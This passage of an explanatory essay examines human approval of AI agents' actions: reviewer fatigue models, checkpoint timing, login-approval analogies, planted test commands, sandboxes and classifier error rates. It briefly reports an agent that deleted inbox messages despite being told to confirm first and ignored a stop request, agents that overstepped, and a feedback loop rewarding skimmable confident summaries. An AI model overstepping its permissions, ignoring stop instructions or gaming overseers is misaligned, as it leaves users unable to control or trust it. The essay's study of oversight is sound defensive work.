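The same reasoning applies to benefits clerks and AI agents. If a benefits agency had to compensate people for every payment it wrongly stopped, its managers would have a financial reason to give clerks more time or fix the program. At present, the maker of an AI agent can add an approval prompt at little expense and leave much of the loss from a bad approval with the user. If the maker had to share that loss, it would have more reason to invest in safer defaults and reliable undo functions. It might also charge more or restrict what the agent can do, and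 users would lose some useful work.

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt new product liability rules that explicitly cover software. The rules let people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that its maker was careless. They cover injury, property damage and the loss of personal data files, but not data used for professional purposes. Only individuals can claim, so a company whose agent deleted its shared branches would have to rely on its contract with the agent's maker.

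## How to improve the human check, and when to replace it

If the makers of AI agents had to pay for bad approvals, they could help users catch more dangers or rely less on them. The right remedy depends on why the check fails. A break may help a tired user, but not one who can't tell what a command does.

### Asking less often

A cautious designer might have the agent ask for approval of everything. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simple model to show how this could backfire. An automatic guard gives each proposed action a risk score, runs those below a threshold and sends the rest to a person, who becomes less reliable as the reviews add up. The chance that the person catches a dangerous action is

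r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, ℓ − C))

where ℓ is the number of reviews already done, C is the reviewer's capacity (the number of reviews they can do before tiring), slope is the reliability they lose with each further review, and r_min is the lowest their reliability can go. Turan set the slope to 0.02 and the minimum to 0.2. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 therefore catches every danger at first, half of them after 50 reviews, and one in five after 65 or more.

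Turan applied the model to 125 possible actions by a coding agent, many of them deliberately hard to judge, and counted 83 as dangerous.

| Reviewer's capacity | Actions sent to the reviewer at the safest setting | Dangers that pass at that setting | Dangers that pass if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A guard that sends the reviewer too few actions lets dangerous actions through unreviewed, and one that sends too many wears the reviewer out before some of the dangerous ones arrive.

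This result depends on the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed and did not measure. Turan credits the idea to earlier work. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) describes a system that assigns cases to reviewers within a limit on each person's workload, but it treats their error rates as fixed. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) accounts for fatigue with software that decides whether an AI or a human expert should handle each case, based partly on how many cases the expert has already done. The software was more accurate than methods that ignore fatigue, but the experts were simulated. When they hardly tired, sharing the work with the AI brought no clear benefit.

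Real fatigue may be much milder than Turan assumed. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of mammogram readers whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, while Turan assumed a drop of 80 percentage points over 40 reviews. At the mammogram readers' rate of decline, reviewing 80 actions instead of 125 would raise the average catch rate by less than three percentage points, so skipping the other 45 would be safer only if they contained fewer than about 4% of the dangers.

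Answering approval prompts may tire people faster than reading mammograms does. Testers in Anthropic's experiment caught about 17% of dangerous commands at first and about 5% later. Turan's model shows a similarly steep fall, but its reviewer catches more when exhausted than the testers did at the start. The model may therefore be right that too many prompts do harm, but its catch rates are far too high.

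Turan's guard can only run an action or ask the user about it. A guard that can also block actions, as Claude Code's classifier can, can stop some dangerous actions without using up the user's attention.

### Asking at a better moment

An agent can also ask when an answer would save the most work. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as planning a trip. People typically looked at the final result. If it was wrong, they searched the agent's steps from the beginning for the first error, corrected it and waited while the agent redid the rest. A late check leaves more steps to search and redo, but constant checks waste time. Zhou and colleagues wrote a program that chooses checkpoints to minimise the expected total time, based on how long each check takes and how likely each step is to go wrong.

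They tested the program with 48 people who supervised simulated agents doing shopping, image editing and a cooking game. The program assumed that the agent got each step right 87.5% to 93% of the time, which meant the agent would finish only about a third of the tasks without an error. Checking along the way cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred it to a single check at the end. It reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, so checkpoints would save less time with a more reliable agent, which would also need fewer of them.

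The program minimises time rather than harm, so it counts a wrong payment, like a wrong item in a shopping cart, only as the seconds needed to redo it. It also assumes that users recognise an error when they look for one, but in the first study they failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems to be.

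*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists other alternatives to approving every action, such as reviewing a plan before the agent starts, flagging irreversible actions, and letting people change a proposed action. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can either ask the user for a simple yes or hand a step back so the user can change its details. Someone who has to fill in the recipient of a file has to think about who should get it.

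### Approvals that need more than a tap

Companies have already had to fix a very similar approval prompt. When someone enters an employee's password, many login systems ask the employee to tap "approve" on their phone. An attacker who has stolen the password can trigger these requests repeatedly until the employee approves one by accident or to make them stop. *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (Weinert, 2022) reports that about 1% of users accept a simple request on the first try. At that rate, an attacker with the passwords of 100 employees has a 63% chance of getting into at least one account by sending each employee one request.

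With *number matching*, the login screen shows a number that the employee must type into the phone. During an attack, the number is on the attacker's screen, so the employee can't approve the login even if they want the notifications to stop. Weinert, who worked at Microsoft, wrote that number matching and extra details about the login eliminated these attacks in studies with real customers. Microsoft was promoting its own product, and Weinert gave no sample sizes, but a large effect is plausible given how number matching works.

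Comparing numbers works much less well than typing one in. Jubur, Saxena and Reegu (2025), in *Usability and Security Analysis of the Compare-and-Confirm Method*, tested a version in which both screens show a code and the user taps "approve" if the codes match. The 65 participants approved at least 95% of the genuine logins, but also about half of the fraudulent ones. A careless user can approve without comparing the codes, but can't type a number they have never seen. In the safety engineers' ranking, typing the number is therefore closer to a guard, and comparing codes is closer to a warning.

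Number matching still fails if a fake login page shows the employee the real number. *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, therefore recommends it only as an interim measure for organisations that can't yet use phishing-resistant logins, such as passkeys. CISA also advises companies to investigate refused login requests, because a refusal may mean that someone has stolen the password.

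Even a simple tap slows logins and causes some to fail. In *DuoLungo*, Prapty and Tsudik (2026) analysed nine months of logins at the University of California, Irvine. Approving a notification took 7.8 seconds on average, and 4.35% of logins failed because the user didn't complete that step. Users found the system easy but annoying. Typing a number takes more work, and on a phone the notification can cover the number. According to Office 365 IT Pros' *Changes Coming to Smoothen Edges in Microsoft Authenticator App* (2025), Microsoft decided to replace the number with a yes-or-no question for logins on the phone that receives the request. Logins from other devices, which include most attacks, would still need the number.

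Number matching wouldn't work the same way for approving an AI agent's commands. It stops an attacker because only the person who started the login can see the number. A harmful command usually comes from the user's own agent, so the user would see the number whether or not the command was harmful, and copying it would prove only that they had read it.

When an agent asks for approval, the user could instead type the fact that matters most. Someone who thinks they are deleting branches on their own computer might notice the mistake if they had to type the name of the shared server. Users might accept this for a few serious actions a week, but not for a hundred prompts a day. Designers would still have to test it, since people could learn to copy the name without thinking.

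### Deciding before seeing the advice

Benefits clerks can anchor on the program's recommendation. One remedy is a *cognitive forcing function*, a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to aviation and medicine, where doctors may have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first one. The benefits program could hide its recommendation until the clerk has recorded a decision.

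Buçinca and colleagues found in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that forcing functions reduced people's acceptance of wrong AI advice more than explanations of the advice did. But people did better with designs they trusted and liked less. The benefit was also greatest for people who enjoy demanding thought, who may need the help least.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent. Three forcing functions failed to reduce the influence of the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy demanding thought. *AI Watchdog* also cites five studies with a total of 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. Making the evidence easier to check could therefore help some reviewers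 more than making them stop and think.

Having reviewers decide before they see the machine's answer only works if they can form an opinion without it. A clerk can read a file and decide whether it looks fraudulent. But an agent's user can't predict the next shell command, so hiding it at first would only cause a delay.

It also uses up much of the time the program was meant to save. Suppose the clerk handles 40 files a day and needs ten minutes to judge a file alone, but two minutes to check a recommendation. Hiding every recommendation would raise the day's work from 80 minutes to 400. Hiding one in ten, chosen at random, would raise it to 112. The clerk would keep practising, and the office could see how often the clerk and the program disagree. The other 36 files would get no direct protection, but the office could use the disagreements to find which kinds of file need a closer look.

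### Test dangers and changes of shift

Airport X-ray machines can insert a picture of a gun or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The machine then displays a message saying it was a test, whether or not the screener spotted it. These tests show screeners threats more often and measure how many they miss.

The earlier formula shows why this could help. In the example with one danger in 1,000 cases, the best criterion was so strict that a person caught almost nothing. If the machine adds 20 test images for every 1,000 bags, real and test threats together make up about 2% of the total, and the best criterion falls from about 3.5 to about 1.9. A screener using that criterion catches about 18% of real dangers and wrongly stops about two harmless bags in 1,000. Real screeners won't follow the formula exactly, but people do lower their criterion when targets are more common.

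Mitchell and colleagues propose similar tests for people who oversee AI agents. They call the planted errors "canaries" and suggest that someone who misses one could take a break, change tasks or be retrained. The test results could also provide a kind of feedback that an office can't normally give, and that helped in two of Robison's three experiments.

Planted tests would be technically easy to add to permission prompts, as Anthropic's experiment showed. A company with 200 developers could show each one a planted command once a month and estimate the group's catch rate to within about seven percentage points. It wouldn't need to keep individual scores, which matters because Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to judge employees' performance.

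Planted tests still suit airport screeners better than agent users. Finding threats is a screener's job, while a developer wants to finish a program and may resent false alarms from their own tool. One test a month is enough to measure a group but not to make danger feel common. At 100 prompts a day, a developer would need about two tests a day to match the 2% rate in the airport example. Developers might also learn to recognise the tests. And tests can't train them to spot a danger that the prompt doesn't show, such as malicious code inside a setup script.

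For those reasons, planted tests would be less useful to users than to a company deciding whether to rely on approval prompts. If developers catch only one planted command in seven, the company knows it needs another safeguard.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend compulsory breaks, shorter shifts and rotation between tasks. Mackworth's volunteers recovered fully after half an hour away from the clock. In Turan's model, five reviewers, each with a capacity of 25 actions, could share the 125 actions and catch every danger because none would get tired. Real reviewers miss things even when fresh, so sharing the work would help less.

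Rotation works for clerks who can pick up any file. It is harder for an agent's user, because a colleague who takes over the approvals doesn't know what the user asked for. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a rotation that avoids this problem, in which people alternate between doing a task with AI and without it. This would also help preserve the skills that Bainbridge expected automation to erode.

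### Making mistakes easier to survive

A safeguard that limits the damage from a mistake can be more useful than one that helps people avoid it. Suppose a team loses 40 hours of work to a bad deletion without a backup and half an hour with one. If the user catches 13.6% of bad deletions and there is no backup, the average loss is 34.6 hours per bad deletion the agent proposes. If the user catches none but a backup works 95% of the time, the average loss is about 2.5 hours. Even if the user caught 90%, the average loss without a backup would be four hours.

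Undo has limits too. It works only if someone notices the mistake before the old copy expires and the agent can't delete that copy. It can't take back a leaked password or an email that someone has read. Salerno and colleagues suggest that permission prompts should show whether an action can be undone, so that users can save their attention for actions that can't.

A delay can make an irreversible action reversible for a while. An agent's emails could wait ten minutes before they go out, and deleted branches could stay in a recycle bin for a month. The delay only helps if someone checks in the meantime, though that person needn't be the agent's user. If the system notified everyone who had worked on a shared branch that it would be deleted that night, a colleague who still needed it could object. However, the agent may have to wait before it can take its next step.

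Restricted environments and hard limits prevent some actions entirely. Codex and Claude Code both offer a restricted environment, called a sandbox. A hard limit might be a spending cap or an account that can't delete anything. The software around the model has to enforce these limits, because a model can ignore an instruction. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. If the agent hadn't had permission to delete messages, they would have been safe even with nobody watching.

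Limits take time to set up, and a tight limit blocks legitimate work. When it does, a user in a hurry may loosen it permanently, as many Claude Code users did with their rules for shell commands. A limit also doesn't prevent mistakes in the actions it allows. For example, a rule that lets an agent email the auditor won't stop it from sending the wrong file.

### What an automatic check must prove

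An automatic check doesn't get tired, but it can make the same mistake thousands of times before anyone notices. Its makers therefore need to measure its misses and false alarms, just as they would for a person.

Yan built a check that uses a language model to read the description of each tool an agent can use and sort the tools by what they can do, such as spend money or delete things. The user's rules then apply to each category. Yan simulated a rule that blocked a whole category, using 120 tools selected to include many difficult cases. The check failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. When it sent doubtful cases to the user, 11% of the tools it should have blocked could still pass without review, and it interrupted 7% of the harmless ones.

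Suppose the same rates applied to an agent's actions, and one in 1,000 of those actions was dangerous. The original check would stop about 41 actions in every 1,000, and roughly one in 47 of those stopped would be dangerous. If the check also stopped doubtful cases, one in 80 would be dangerous. Asking the user about doubtful cases would catch slightly more dangers, but only if the user kept reading the prompts even though a larger share of them were false alarms.

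Confidence scores were also a poor guide to which cases needed a person. Yan ran the check ten times on each of ten difficult tools, and five got different labels across runs. Yet only three of the 120 tools had confidence scores low enough to go to the user. Yan concluded that the check wasn't reliable enough to be a security barrier by itself.

A miss rate also depends on which dangers the test includes. Anthropic's classifier missed 11% of the planted commands in the experiment with testers, but 17% of the real cases in which an agent had gone too far. The rate depends, too, on who decides what counts as a miss. Turan had AI models play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The cautious one marked 45 of the 125 actions as safe, and the pragmatic one marked 87. A company could improve its classifier's score without changing the classifier, by choosing a more relaxed reviewer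 to label the test actions.

Even a very accurate automatic check can't detect a preference that the user hasn't expressed. Yan distinguishes between what a task requires and what a user wants to decide personally. If someone asks an agent to book a ride to the airport, paying for the ride is part of the task, but they may want to see the price first. An automatic check can compare the payment with the request, which doesn't mention this preference.

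Past approvals aren't a reliable guide to what the user wants, so it is better to ask a question that only the user can answer, such as "Should I delete the branches on the shared server too, or only the ones on your computer?" The user doesn't need to understand a shell command to answer it. The automatic check still has to recognise that the request is ambiguous. Most of the mistakes Anthropic examined in its own classifier happened at this step.

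### Redesigning the human's job or handing it over

Mitchell and colleagues think developers should design agents around the needs of the people who oversee them, and treat those needs as no less important than the agents' capabilities. They argue that relying on agents wears down the attention and skill that oversight requires. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers train agents on users' approvals, tired users reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, and the next agents become even harder to oversee.

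Because people already approve nearly everything, Anthropic and other developers who use classifiers have the classifier handle routine decisions and ask the user about only a few important ones. Anthropic's experiment strongly supports using a classifier for routine decisions, but it didn't test leaving the important ones to the user.

Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions as it works through a plan. That is a good reason to doubt that people will adapt, but also a reason to take fast, routine decisions away from them. They also argue that better tools won't be enough, because no screen can make up for a session that is too long or a reviewer who doesn't know the subject, so employers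 have to change working conditions as well.

The main weakness of these proposals is the lack of trials. Much of the supporting research comes from other kinds of automation, and some of the measures are presented as new ideas. Using several measures together, as recommended, would also take time away from the work the agent was supposed to speed up.

The two positions overlap, since Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automatic checks for anything that doesn't need human judgement. They differ more over how to support the user once those checks are in place. A user who no longer sees routine prompts gets less practice and encounters danger less often, so they need better screens, more time and perhaps training for the remaining decisions. A developer who only adds the classifier saves the user time but doesn't prepare them for those decisions.

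The choice between improving the human check and replacing it depends on whether an action can be undone, how often it comes up, and who knows enough to judge it.

| Decision | Can someone undo it? | How often it comes up | Who knows most | Most suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a project file | Yes | Constantly | The user, after seeing the result | No prompt, with saved versions and a later review |
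| Run code from an unfamiliar package | Not if it leaks a password | Often | Software that can inspect the code | A sandbox without access to passwords, plus a classifier |
| Delete branches on a shared server | Yes, if there is a backup | Rarely | The user and their colleagues | A plain question about what the user meant, then a delay |
| Pay a new supplier | Often not | Rarely | The person who ordered the goods | A careful review by that person and a second employee |
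| Stop a benefit payment | Only partly | Often | The claimant | A clerk's own judgement, after hearing from the claimant |

Classifiers and technical limits suit the first two rows, where prompts would be frequent and the user has little to add when approving them. The proposals from Mitchell and colleagues suit the third and fourth, where decisions are rare enough for a person to take time over them and the person has information that the software lacks. A second employee helps most if they check separate evidence, for example by phoning the supplier on a number that didn't come from the invoice.

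Some decisions are frequent, hard to undo and dependent on personal knowledge. An agent that answers a manager's email might write a hundred replies a day, any of which could make a promise that only the manager knows the company can't keep. A classifier without that information can't catch the problem, and the manager won't read a hundred drafts carefully. The company could instead let the agent send only routine replies, such as meeting confirmations, and have the manager handle any reply that would commit the company to something.

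Stopping a benefit payment is difficult for the same reasons. The office can repay the money later, but that won't necessarily undo an eviction. A more alert clerk or a better program would help, but neither can check a payslip that isn't in the file. If the office wrote to claimants and waited for a reply before stopping their payments, some honest claimants could clear up the mistake while they still had their rent money. The office would also keep paying some fraudulent claims for a few more weeks.
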